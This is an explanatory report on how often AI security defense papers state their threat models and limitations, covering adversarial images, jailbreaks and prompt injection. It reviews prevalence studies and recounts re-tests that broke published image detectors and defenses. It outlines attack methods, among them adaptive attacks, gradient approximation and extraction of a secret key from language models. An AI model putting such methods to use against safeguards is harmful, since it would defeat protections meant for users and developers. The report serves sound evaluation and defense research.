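# How Often Published AI Safety Defenses State Their Threat Models and Limitations

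## What it means to state a threat model and a limitation

In AI security, a defense is a method for keeping an AI system from failing when someone tries to make it fail. The oldest large body of work concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs, mostly images, that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Language models brought two more problems. In a jailbreak, a user gets the model to produce material that its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page. Other defenses include unlearning, which removes a body of knowledge from a trained language model; concept erasure, which stops an image generator from producing a given subject or style; and watermarking, which leaves a hidden signal in generated text or images so that software can recognize them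 later. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,000 papers on such attacks and defenses posted between 2021 and July 2024.

A defense paper usually reports its result as a number. For jailbreaks, the number is often the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Suppose a defense lowers that rate from 60 percent to 2 percent. This result is much stronger if the attackers were specialists who had studied the defense for a month than if they were people pasting in old prompts from the internet.

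A threat model states the goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy of the attacker that a defense is claimed to withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defenses, treats the threat model as part of the defense because a claim without one is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. Researchers who haven't specified an attacker can answer every successful attack by saying they never meant to defend against that attacker. If "robust" instead means robust against everyone, the claim is trivial to refute, since an unrestricted attacker could replace the whole picture or edit the model's parameters.

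### The four parts

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses the four-part division. Other schemes have three or more parts, and *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) uses six, but the schemes overlap heavily in content.

The goal is what the attacker wants to happen. An attacker may want an image classifier to give any wrong label, or one particular wrong label. Sometimes error matters mainly in one direction. The maker of a malware detector worries much more about a malicious program that passes as harmless than about a harmless program flagged as malicious.

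An attacker's knowledge and capabilities are easy to confuse. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates what an attacker can see from what an attacker can alter. For example, an attacker may have a full copy of a model's parameters but be unable to change them in the deployed system. Capabilities also include how much the attacker may change an input and how many queries the attacker may send.

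Researchers loosely call an attacker white-box if they know the model's internals and black-box if they can only query the model. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access to language models. A white-box attacker sees the parameters and internal states and can compute gradients, which show how small changes to an input would change the output. One kind of black-box attacker receives the model's numerical scores for every possible output, and the other receives only the finished text.

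The attacker's strategy is how they use their knowledge and capabilities to reach their goal. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of malware detection on Android phones, expresses the goal as a score and defines the best strategy as the modification, among all those the attacker can make, that scores highest given what the attacker knows. A competent attacker's strategy therefore follows from the rest of the threat model. Authors who grant their attacker full knowledge but test a method that ignores it have tested a weaker attacker than the one they described.

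### An attacker who knows the design

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini and colleagues applied this principle to machine learning, saying that authors should assume the attacker knows how the defense works, even when the attacker cannot see the model's parameters. Defenders may still keep small secrets if they can easily replace a leaked secret and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Random numbers generated anew for each input meet both conditions, but a single fixed random vector added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

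An adaptive attack applies the principle. It is designed for the particular defense under test, with knowledge of how that defense works, and is limited only by the threat model. A static test set, by contrast, is a fixed collection of old attacks that researchers reuse unchanged against a new defense. Nasr and colleagues described static sets as common practice for jailbreaks and prompt injections. The prompts in such a set worked on some earlier model when they were published, so a defense can score well by blocking those prompts and little else. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) still calls for tests against attackers who know the defense mechanism, and cites Kerckhoffs in support.

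Researchers disagree about how much computing power a threat model should grant the attacker. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, held that artificial caps are meaningless, because a defense that takes ten seconds to defeat is no more robust than one that takes one second. Nasr and colleagues likewise did not consider a defense robust if a cluster of graphics processors could defeat it in a day. Apruzzese and colleagues argue instead that no system is foolproof, that security measures work by raising the attacker's costs, and that the attackers on record mostly use simple tactics. On that view, increasing the time from one second to ten could be worth something if the attacker has to repeat the attack a million times.

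The two positions are easier to reconcile than they look. Authors who claim only to make an attack harder can state in the threat model how much effort they assume an attacker can spend, for example 1,000 queries, and others can then check the claim. A threat model can be clear but unrealistic, since real attackers may not face that limit. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) says that a threat model defines a hypothetical attacker, who may resemble nobody in the real world.

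### Limitations and unstated assumptions

*REAL ML* (Smith, Amershi and colleagues, 2022) defines limitations as drawbacks in the design or execution of research that may affect its findings and claims. It distinguishes them from research ethics and from the work's later effects on society. In a defense paper, a limitation is a condition, stated in the paper, under which its claim fails or was not tested.

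A threat model specifies which attackers a claim covers, while a limitation identifies where the claim fails or lacks evidence. Suppose researchers claim that their classifier withstands small changes to pixels. "The attacker may change each pixel by a small amount" is part of the threat model. "We tried the method only on small pictures in ten categories" is a limitation, and so is "our search for harmful changes stopped after 20 steps." The second limitation is more useful to disclose because it concerns an attacker within the threat model, and a longer search might overturn the result.

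If a paper's claim depends on a condition that the paper does not mention, that condition is an unstated assumption. Readers cannot take it into account, and often nobody notices it until an attack succeeds.

Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us?*, gave two purposes for reporting limitations: to declare what might undermine the validity of the claims, and to guide people who want to use or extend the work. Smith and colleagues drew on a procedure from medical research in which authors say where in the study the limitation arose, how it could affect the results, what alternatives they had and what they did to reduce its effect. A statement such as "Future work could consider stronger attacks" gives almost none of this information.

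Some failures involve no attacker, as when a robot's sensors degrade in fog. For these failures, *Towards Safe World Models* recommends describing the operating conditions, such as the test environment and sensor quality, instead of inventing an adversary.

### Four grades of disclosure

The four grades below for judging papers are this report's own and don't come from any standard or conference. The right-hand column gives invented examples of wording about an image classifier whose makers claim it withstands changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

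| Grade | What the paper contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | No description of the attacker | "Our classifier is robust to adversarial examples." |
| Named | A label and nothing more | "Our classifier is robust to white-box attacks." |
| Specified | All four parts of the threat model | "The attacker wants any wrong label, knows the model and the defense completely, may change every pixel by at most 8/255, and designs the attack around the defense." |
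| Tested | All four parts, and an evaluation against an attacker who uses every stated power | The same statement, followed by results from attacks that the authors built for this defense and ran within the 8/255 limit |

Computers store each color value in a picture as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker move any value up or down by up to eight steps, a change that people can hardly see. This is a bound on the L∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single pixel and does not limit how many pixels change (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of defended classifiers, used 8/255 as the fixed limit for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color images.

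If a paper states no threat model, readers cannot tell whether an attacker who paints over half the picture counts. The label "white-box" sets no limit on the size of the change and does not fully specify what the attacker knows. Athalye and colleagues avoided such labels because researchers had used them to mean different things. They instead listed what an attacker might or might not know: the architecture and parameters, the training algorithm and data, the random choices made during use, and whether the attacker can send queries and what those queries return. Their example of a complete claim fits in one sentence: 90 percent accuracy, with distortion of at most 0.031 in the L∞ norm (8/255 as a decimal), against an attacker with full white-box access.

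*Omni* (2020), which proposes defending classifiers with a varied group of models, shows how a paper can reach "specified" but go no further. Its threat model gives the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and openly excludes adaptive attacks. But an attacker who knows the target model's internals and does not design attacks around the defense is not making full use of that knowledge.

Even "tested" means only that the authors tried to break the defense, which may still fail. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed thirteen defenses from leading conferences, although the original evaluations of those defenses had included attempts at adaptive attacks.

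Grades apply to single papers. To learn about a whole literature, reviewers do a prevalence study, in which they read a defined set of papers and count how many show a given feature or flaw. The disclosure rate is the share of papers that state a given item, such as a threat model. (In computer security, "disclosure" often means reporting a vulnerability to a vendor.) Some conferences try to raise the rate by requiring authors to answer a checklist of questions about their paper when they submit it.

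### Why a measured figure is only an upper bound

For the image classifier, a test comes down to one quantity. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under the worst change the threat model allows. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the test images, $y_i$ the correct label of image $x_i$, $f$ the classifier and $\Delta$ the set of permitted changes, here all those that move no color value by more than 8/255. Then

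$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\;\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

The bracketed term equals 1 if the classifier labels the altered image correctly and 0 otherwise. Because of the minimum, an image counts only if no change permitted by $\Delta$ fools the classifier.

Nobody can test every allowed version of an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 color values, and each may take up to 17 levels (eight up, eight down, or no change). One picture can therefore have as many as 17 to the power of 3,072 versions, a number with 3,780 digits. Croce and colleagues noted that solving the problem exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no efficient general method is known.

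Researchers therefore run an attack, which searches for one harmful change to each image, and count the images that survive. This replaces the minimum over all permitted changes with the value at one particular change, $\delta_i$, which can never be lower than the minimum. Some surviving images are safe, but others have a harmful change that the search missed, so the measured figure is always at or above the true one, and a weak search raises it. Certified methods give a lower bound by proving for individual images that no permitted change can succeed, but the proofs often cover far fewer images than are safe.

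Suppose a classifier labels 100 unmodified images correctly. Its makers run a generic attack from earlier work, the classifier still labels 90 of the images correctly, and they report 90 percent robust accuracy. A second team studies the defense and designs an attack for it, and the classifier now labels only 12 correctly. The classifier hasn't changed, so its robust accuracy on these images was never above 12 percent, and may be lower. If the generic attack had already caused errors on three of those 12, the classifier labels only nine correctly under both attacks, and nine percent is the better estimate. Athalye and colleagues recommended this way of counting, which uses the most successful attack for each image. If someone then proved five of the images safe, the true value would be between five and nine percent.

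Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, defined a model's obscurity to an attack as the gap between its true risk and the risk measured with that attack. In the invented case, the generic attack missed at least 78 percentage points of failure. Real gaps can be almost as wide. PixelDefend cleans an image with a generative model before it reaches the classifier. In their experiments, it had 75 percent accuracy under the kind of evaluation its makers had used and less than 10 percent under a stronger attack, both with the 8/255 limit.

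### Three ways to classify a break

A break is a later result showing that a defense does not deliver what its paper claimed or implied. What a break proves depends on the threat model. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote that attack papers should evaluate a defense under the threat model stated in the defense paper. In their example, a defense claims to resist changes with an L2 norm (the straight-line distance between two images) of no more than 1.5, so an attacker must stay within that limit to refute the claim. Successful attacks using changes measured in another way may be important research because they show that the defense has limited practical use, but they do not refute the claim.

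If an attack within the stated threat model breaks a defense, the defense's claim was false. *PixelDefend* reported 46 percent accuracy with an ordinary classifier and image changes of at most 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept to that limit and reduced accuracy to 9 percent. A successful attacker may also be weaker than the threat model allows. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, used an attacker who can only send queries, does not know which defense is in place and draws on publicly circulating prompts. A success by that attacker also disproves a claim that the defense stops stronger attackers, while a failure is only weak evidence for such a claim.

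A break outside the stated threat model does not refute a paper's claim, but it shows that the claim is narrower than many readers thought. Adversarial training, in the version Madry and colleagues published in 2018, trains a classifier on images altered by an attack. Athalye and colleagues could not refute its claims about L∞ changes, but they cited work by others showing that it gives only limited protection against changes measured by other norms. Carlini and colleagues would not call that finding about other norms a break. This report uses "break" more broadly because some papers imply more than they claim, and it labels such breaks "outside" so that authors are not blamed for promises they did not make.

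If a paper doesn't state its threat model, or leaves out the part that matters, readers can't tell whether a successful attack disproves its claim. Something close to this happened with image quilting, a defense that rebuilds a picture from small patches of clean ones. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero against the strongest of a group of defenses that included quilting. In a footnote, they added that the defense might be stronger against an attacker who lacks complete information about the exact quilting process, citing a personal communication with its authors. The attack disproves the original claim only if that claim didn't depend on secrecy, and readers can't determine whether it did from a condition that surfaced in private correspondence.

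## What the counts of threat models and admitted flaws show

A literature search found no study that counts how many AI defense papers in a sample state a threat model or a limitation, but four reviews come close enough to be useful. Arp, Quiring and colleagues looked for ten common flaws in papers that use machine learning for security tasks, such as detecting malware (*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, 2020). Evertz, Risse and colleagues looked for nine flaws in papers on language models and security (*Chasing Shadows*, 2025). Apruzzese and colleagues examined which attackers researchers assume when they attack or defend machine learning. Ndayipfukamiye, Ding and colleagues classified security tools built on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network learns to produce imitation data while a second learns to spot it (*Adversarial Defense in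 Cybersecurity*, 2025). They have since extended their review to papers published up to June 2026.

| Review | Papers read | Where and when the papers appeared | Coding | Agreement between coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arp and colleagues | 30 | Four leading security conferences, over ten years | Two of six reviewers per paper, and a third for disputes | 0.832 (Krippendorff's alpha) |
| Evertz and colleagues | 72 | Four security and four software engineering conferences, 2023 to 2024 | Two of fifteen reviewers per paper, neither seeing the other's ratings at first | 0.55 (Fleiss' kappa, average of nine flaws) |
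| Apruzzese and colleagues | 88, of which 24 concern defenses | The same four security conferences, 2019 to 2021 | Systematic reading, modeled on Arp's study | No figure in the main text |
| Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues | 289, of which 231 report experiments | Journals and conferences, January 2021 to June 2026 | A primary reviewer and a verifier | 0.86 (Cohen's kappa), for the selection of papers only |

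On all three agreement scales, 1 means the coders always agreed and 0 means they agreed no more often than they would by chance.

### How many papers describe the attacker

The most relevant figure comes from Arp and colleagues, who found a flaw called "inappropriate threat model" at least partly present in more than half of the 30 papers they reviewed. The definition is narrower than the name suggests. A paper has this flaw if the researchers did not consider attacks on the machine learning itself, such as altering inputs to slip past the classifier (evasion) or tampering with the training data (poisoning). Researchers presenting a malware detector might describe malware writers in detail, but their paper would still have the flaw if they never considered what those writers would do once they knew about the detector. Other researchers might discuss evasion at length, and so avoid the flaw,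 without ever saying how much an attacker can change.

The sample is also small. More than half of 30 papers means at least 16, and the count can't exceed 22, because the second most common of the ten flaws affected 73 percent of the papers. Taking the lower count, the observed share is $\hat p = 16/30 = 0.533$. A standard way to get a 95% interval for a share in a small sample is Wilson's formula, with $n = 30$ and $z = 1.96$:

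$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} = \frac{0.597 \pm 0.190}{1.128}$$

A count of 16 papers gives an interval of 36 to 70 percent for the true rate among similar papers, while a count of 22 would give 56 to 86 percent.

Even that range understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes a random sample. Arp and colleagues skimmed ten years of conference papers, picked 30 that used machine learning prominently and covered a variety of topics, and acknowledged that this selection was not entirely free of bias. Four of the 30 papers present attacks rather than defenses, using encrypted traffic to work out which websites a person is visiting.

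Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues had a much larger sample and asked a broader question. They gave each of their 289 papers one code for the main threat or data problem it addresses. When the full text named nothing specific, they coded the paper "general or unspecified" rather than guess. This code went to 196 papers (67.8 percent), most of which propose ways to detect attacks or anomalies. Of the 200 detection papers in the sample, 179 received it.

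The other 93 papers don't necessarily have a threat model. In 43 of them, the main problem is a shortage of training examples, often of rare attacks, and in nine it is a mismatch between the training data and the data encountered in use. Neither problem involves an attacker. Another ten address unknown or changing threats. The remaining 31 papers, or 10.7 percent of the total, mainly address evasion (18), leakage of private information (11) or poisoning (2). This lower figure could miss some threat models because each paper got only one main code, so a paper coded under scarce data may still describe an attacker.

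The 21 papers on "hardening" are the closest match to AI safety defenses because they use GANs to make a detector withstand inputs designed to fool it. Thirteen of them mainly address evasion. Researchers trying to stop an attacker apparently name the attack more often than those trying to detect intrusions. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues warn, however, that the overlap between hardening and evasion is partly due to their definitions, since they define hardening as a response to evasion. A paper can also name evasion without stating what the attacker knows or how many attempts are allowed.

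Apruzzese and colleagues come closest to examining the threat models themselves. Most of the 24 defense papers assume by default that the attacker has perfect knowledge. Some assume the attacker knows less, a choice Apruzzese and colleagues defend because such attackers are the more likely threat in practice.

Researchers disagree about what counts as perfect knowledge, the level of attacker knowledge that Kerckhoffs's principle seems to require. One paper gives a white-box attacker "complete knowledge of the model architecture, parameters, and training data." In another, white-box attackers know the architecture and parameters but "do not have access to the training data." A third paper calls nearly the same attacker gray-box. A defense that works only while its training data stay secret could pass a white-box test under the second definition and fail under the first.

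The label "black-box" is no more reliable. In one paper, a black-box attacker knows nothing about the target model and has no substitute data, while in another the attacker already has models trained for the same task. The attacker's capabilities were also hard to determine. Some authors wrote that the attacker has "access" to a model without saying whether this meant reading it or changing it, and most said only that a query returns "a probability," which could mean one score or a full list. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the box labels and stating whether the attacker's knowledge of each system component is perfect, limited or zero.

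A reviewer who counted every paper containing the term "white-box" as stating a threat model would report a high disclosure rate but learn little about what the papers claim.

### How often authors admit a flaw

Two of the reviews recorded whether authors discussed the flaws in their own work. Arp and colleagues looked for ten flaws and found at least three in every paper, but authors had discussed only 22 percent of the instances. Evertz and colleagues found at least one flaw in every paper, and authors had discussed 15.7 percent of the instances.

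An unmentioned flaw can matter a lot. Arp and colleagues tested a detector for malicious Android apps. It caught 96 percent of the malicious apps when they came from Chinese app stores and the harmless ones came from Google Play, but only 85 percent when both kinds came from Google Play. In the first test, the detector had apparently learned partly to tell the stores apart.

The 22 percent probably understates how candid authors are, because the reviewers marked a flaw as absent if the authors had corrected it or narrowed their claims to allow for it. Suppose ten papers test a detector on apps from a single store. Four state that their results hold only for that store, two mention the problem but claim more anyway, and four don't mention it. Under this rule, the first four papers have no flaw, so the rate of discussion is two out of six, or 33 percent, even though six of the ten papers disclosed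 the problem. The rule makes sense for counting mistakes, but it leaves out the most useful kind of disclosure, which is limiting a claim to what the evidence supports.

The 15.7 percent figure has a different weakness, because it includes flaws that reviewers thought likely but could not confirm, and it averages over flaws that researchers discussed at very different rates. When researchers used a language model to label data without checking the labels, such as when one model judges whether a jailbreak of another succeeded, they discussed the problem in 60 percent of cases. They discussed data leakage, where test material may have been in the model's training data, in 21 percent of cases, and they never discussed three of the nine flaws.

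One of those three, which Evertz and colleagues call model ambiguity, accounts for much of the low average. A paper has this flaw when it doesn't identify the exact version of the model its authors used. The flaw was at least partly present in 62 of the 72 papers and makes up nearly a quarter of all the flaws they counted. Leaving it out raises the share of flaws discussed to about 21 percent, close to Arp's figure. It is also odd to expect authors to discuss this flaw, since anyone who notices that a version number is missing will normally just add it.

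Still, leaving out the model version can undermine a defense paper. Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key with instructions to keep it confidential, then made 1,000 attempts on each version to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. The attempts succeeded 4.6 percent of the time against one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.1 percent of the time against a slightly later version sold under the same name. Compressing a model by storing its parameters at lower precision also changed the success rate. For one copy of CodeLlama 7b, an open model for writing code, attacks succeeded 15 percent of the time at four bits per parameter and 70 percent at two. If researchers add a filter to GPT-3.5 Turbo and report that 5 percent of attacks succeed, but don't give the version, readers can't tell whether the filter achieved anything.

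Another of the nine flaws is closer to a missing limitation. In 34 papers, authors extended their findings to models they had not tested, for instance from a small open model to large commercial ones, and they discussed the problem in five. In a defense paper, this flaw amounts to an unstated assumption that other models behave like the tested one.

Evertz and colleagues also broke down their results by topic, including 24 papers on the security of language models and 14 on the safety of generative AI. On average, 19.91 percent of the nine flaws were fully present in a security paper and 19.84 percent in a safety paper, or just under two flaws each. Both groups are in the middle of the range, which runs from 15.28 percent for papers on fuzzing (testing software by feeding it unusual inputs) to 27.78 percent for papers on repairing vulnerable code. The breakdown covers only how often flaws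 occur, so it can't be used to tell whether safety researchers are more candid than others. The 15.7 percent covers all 72 papers together. The topics also mix papers that propose defenses with papers that don't.

Authors may leave out a flaw because they haven't noticed it or because they would rather not mention it. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 authors from the 30 papers about their findings, and 49 replied, covering 13 papers. All 49 agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the ten flaws. They named 2.77 on average, while the reviewers had found at least three in every paper, and their agreement with the reviewers' findings averaged 63 percent. When asked about security papers in general, 92 percent said that testing only in the laboratory was a frequent flaw. Inappropriate threat models were not among the four flaws they most often called frequent.

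Arp and colleagues concluded that researchers lack awareness of these flaws, but allowed that some may have deliberately avoided discussing them. The survey is consistent with both explanations. Respondents who anonymously admitted a flaw may have known about it when they wrote the paper or learned of it from the reviewers' study, which nearly all of them had read. Those who replied may also be more willing to admit mistakes than those who didn't.

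Among papers on GANs, authors describe what they built far more thoroughly than how sure they are that it works. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues checked the 231 papers with experiments for a list of details:

| Detail reported | Papers (of 231) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration of the GAN | 230 | 99.6% |
| Comparison with another method | 207 | 89.6% |
| Test with components removed, to see which part helps | 31 | 13.4% |
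| Code, data or other materials made public | 17 | 7.4% |
| Repeated runs | 16 | 6.9% |
| Confidence interval | 9 | 3.9% |
| Random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) | 2 | 0.9% |

Training a GAN involves chance, so a single run may have been lucky. Even a short statement such as "we trained the system once" would be a useful limitation. The review includes limitations as one of eight yes-or-no criteria, but a paper needed to meet only six to count as high quality. Of the 231 papers, 109 did, and the total score doesn't show which of them stated any limitations.

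### Why these figures are proxies

Most of these papers use AI to protect other systems rather than protecting AI itself. Arp and colleagues and Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues mainly reviewed machine learning used for security tasks, and 34 of the 72 papers that Evertz and colleagues read also used it that way. Researchers who build an intrusion detector usually have intruders in mind and may not think about someone attacking the detector. Researchers who build a jailbreak defense can hardly avoid thinking about the person writing the jailbreak, so their disclosure rate could well be higher.

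It could also be lower, because three of the four reviews drew wholly or partly on leading security conferences, where threat models are a familiar part of a paper. Researchers also publish defenses for AI systems at machine learning conferences, where norms may differ, and as preprints without peer review.

A count of flaws also measures something different from a count of statements. None of Evertz's nine flaws concerns threat models, so a paper could avoid all nine and never describe an attacker, or describe its attacker completely and still have several flaws.

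A few other surveys count threat models directly. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 programs that scan source code for security holes, found 28 papers that describe an attacker model. Twelve assume the attacker has no knowledge of the software, seven assume some knowledge, and five assume full access to the source code. These add up to 24, so at least four of the 28 describe an attacker without specifying which of these levels of knowledge the attacker has.

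*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), which covers AI systems that use tools and act on their own, counted 77 attack papers that state the attacker's access to the model and 79 that state the attacker's objective. Its percentages for other capabilities fit a base of 86 papers. If that is the number of attack papers in the survey, about nine in ten state the attacker's access. Attack researchers have more reason to state this than defense researchers do, because an attack is more impressive if it needs less access, while a precise threat model for a defense mostly gives critics something to test.

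*From Models to Services* (2026) may be the closest to a direct count of defenses. It codes 120 studies on the security of AI models offered as online services, and four of its columns apply only to defenses. However, the table sorts studies by their content, and a reviewer can often infer the assumed attacker even when it isn't stated in the paper.

Other evidence covers only particular fields. Researchers have stated that most unlearning papers give no threat model, and others have counted limitations sections in language-processing papers. The share of image defenses tested with adaptive attacks has risen. None of this evidence shows how often AI defenses as a whole state their threat models or limitations.

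### What a direct count would need

The first requirement is a random sample of papers that propose a defense for an AI system. To estimate a share to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence and no idea beforehand what the share is, a study needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{d^2}$$

papers. For a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 97 papers, and for 5 points it is 385. By the same formula, the 24 defense papers that Apruzzese and colleagues read would give a margin of 20 points, even if they were a random sample.

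Reporting habits probably differ between fields, so each field needs its own sample. Sampling 97 papers from each of six fields (adversarial images, jailbreaks, prompt injection, unlearning, concept erasure and watermarking) would give 582 papers. Two coders per paper would make 1,164 readings, about eight times as many as Evertz's fifteen reviewers did. A comparison between two groups of 97 would still have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the study could miss a modest improvement after a conference introduced a checklist.

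A sample can also become biased after it is drawn if researchers cannot obtain some of the papers. Ndayipfukamiye and colleagues could not obtain 410 of the 718 papers they wanted to read in full, and nobody knows whether those papers were better or worse than the ones they obtained. Free preprints make this less of a problem for AI defenses, but authors often revise a preprint after peer review, so coders would have to decide in advance which version to read. If they read both, they would also learn whether authors added a threat model when revising.

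The second requirement is a codebook, a set of written rules for deciding whether a paper states an item. The codebook below uses invented examples from a paper proposing a jailbreak filter.

| Item | Counts as stated | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "The attacker wants instructions that the model's developers want it to refuse." | "We consider malicious users." |
| Knowledge | "The attacker knows how the filter works and has its parameters, but not its training data." | "We consider a white-box attacker." |
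| Capabilities | "The attacker may send 1,000 queries and sees only the finished text." | "The attacker has query access." |
| Strategy | "The attacker designs prompts specifically to get past this filter." | "We use state-of-the-art attacks." |
| Scope | "We do not cover attackers who can retrain the model." | No mention of excluded attackers |
| Limitation | "We tested only English prompts, so the filter may fail in other languages." | "Future work could include more languages." |

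The row on scope follows a suggestion in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), an essay on what AI developers can learn from computer security. It argues that listing a few excluded threats is only a start, and that a short threat model section should let readers who think of a new threat tell whether the system is meant to withstand it. Few papers are likely to meet that standard, so coders could record separately whether a paper excludes any threats.

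The examples above are clear cases, but coders would need rules for unclear ones. Arp and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt, which is fair when counting mistakes. In a count of threat models, doing the same would credit papers with statements they never made. If two coders disagree about whether a paper limits the number of queries, its readers can't be sure either, and the item should count as not stated. Coders should also mark claims that authors have narrowed, so that careful papers don't drop out of the count as they did in Arp's.

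The third requirement is double coding. Two people read each paper without seeing each other's answers, and a third settles disagreements, much as in Arp's and Evertz's studies. The agreement figure has to come from the answers before anyone discusses them. Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

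Suppose two coders check whether 100 papers state a given item, and they agree on 90. If each coder answers "stated" for half the papers, they would agree on 50 percent by chance, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.8. If each answers "stated" for 90 papers, they would agree on 82 percent by chance, and kappa is 0.44. A study should therefore publish both raw agreement and kappa for every item, since a low kappa can mean that the coders were confused or that nearly every paper states the item.

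Limitations will be harder to code than threat models. Evertz's reviewers agreed well on whether authors had varied their prompts (kappa of 0.77), which a reader can check in the text. They agreed much less on whether authors had claimed too much about models they hadn't tested (0.27), which takes judgment. Coders will need the same kind of judgment to decide whether a sentence names a real condition for failure or just makes a polite remark about future work. A trial round on a few dozen papers would show where the coding rules are too vague. Arp and colleagues revised their definitions twice during their study and rechecked all the completed reviews each time.

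Even with a perfect codebook, coders will miss unstated assumptions. One way around this is to add a second sample of defenses that other researchers later broke. Each successful attack shows which condition the defense depended on, and coders can check whether the original paper mentioned it.

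## Defenses against adversarial images

Researchers have re-tested one another's image defenses since at least 2017, so this field has the longest record of which published claims held up. Three large re-tests, from 2017, 2018 and 2020, cover 32 methods. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, worked on all three, so they are not fully independent. But anyone can easily check a successful attack by running the published code and seeing whether the classifier mislabels the pictures.

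### Ten detectors, 2017

By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label altered images correctly had failed. Some researchers tried to detect and reject the altered images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They considered three attackers: one who does not know that the detector exists, one who knows the detector and all its parameters, and one who knows the training method but not the parameters or the exact training data.

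Six of the ten detectors did much worse than expected even against an attacker who knew nothing about them. One, which examines the classifier's inner layers, caught 99 percent of images altered by simple attacks. When Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general-purpose attack, the best version of the detector they could train caught 81 percent of the altered images and wrongly flagged 28 percent of the normal ones. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five of the ten detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple image datasets.

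Another detector worked because of a quirk in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. It identified altered images by a statistical pattern, which Carlini and Wagner traced to the border pixels. These are almost always exactly zero in real MNIST images, and the attacks had raised them slightly. The pattern disappeared on CIFAR-10.

The most effective of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the answers agree. Their first attack designed for it failed, and the detector still caught 60 percent of the altered images. They then rewrote the attack to fool many random versions of the network at once, and it succeeded 98 percent of the time. Researchers who stopped after the first attack could have truthfully reported that their defense withstood an adaptive attack. The successful attack had to change CIFAR-10 images about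 five times as much as an attack on an undefended classifier, although people still couldn't see the difference. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

They recommended that authors test against strong attacks and on datasets besides MNIST, show that an attacker who knows the defense still fails, and release their code. They said most of the papers had followed none of this advice. The makers of seven of the ten detectors did not share their code even when asked.

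### Nine defenses from one conference, 2018

A year later, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. All nine papers claimed white-box robustness based on experiments. The study excluded two papers with mathematical proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Attacks that stayed within the papers' own threat models broke six of the nine defenses completely and one partly.

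All seven had the same weakness. Strong attacks usually follow the gradient, changing the image a little at a time in whichever direction most increases the classifier's error. If a defense spoils the gradient, the attack can miss harmful changes that still exist. Athalye and colleagues called this effect obfuscated gradients and found three causes. Some defenses include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others add randomness, which changes the gradient's direction each time. Others run a long repeated computation that makes the gradient extremely small or large. In each case, the attack worked again when it used a reasonable approximation of the gradient.

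Researchers who proposed these defenses had often considered or tested something close to the attack that later succeeded. One team, which proposed randomly resizing and padding each image, considered an attack that averages over many random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran an attack of that kind and reduced accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero. Another team proposed randomly dropping some of the network's internal signals and tested this defense only with a single-step attack. Its accuracy also fell to zero when it was attacked later.

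Thermometer encoding, which rewrites each color value as a string of ones and zeros, weakened the adversarial training it was combined with. Its developers had measured 80 percent accuracy for the combination using their own attack. Under the new attack, the combination had 30 percent accuracy, compared with 47 percent for adversarial training alone.

One of the seven methods measures how far an image lies from its neighbors, and its authors told Athalye and colleagues that they had not intended it as a defense. It was included because the paper describing it argued that attackers would find it hard to evade. Without it, the count is six of eight. The partial failure was Defense-GAN, which replaces each image with the closest one that a generative model can produce. The attack on it succeeded 45 percent of the time.

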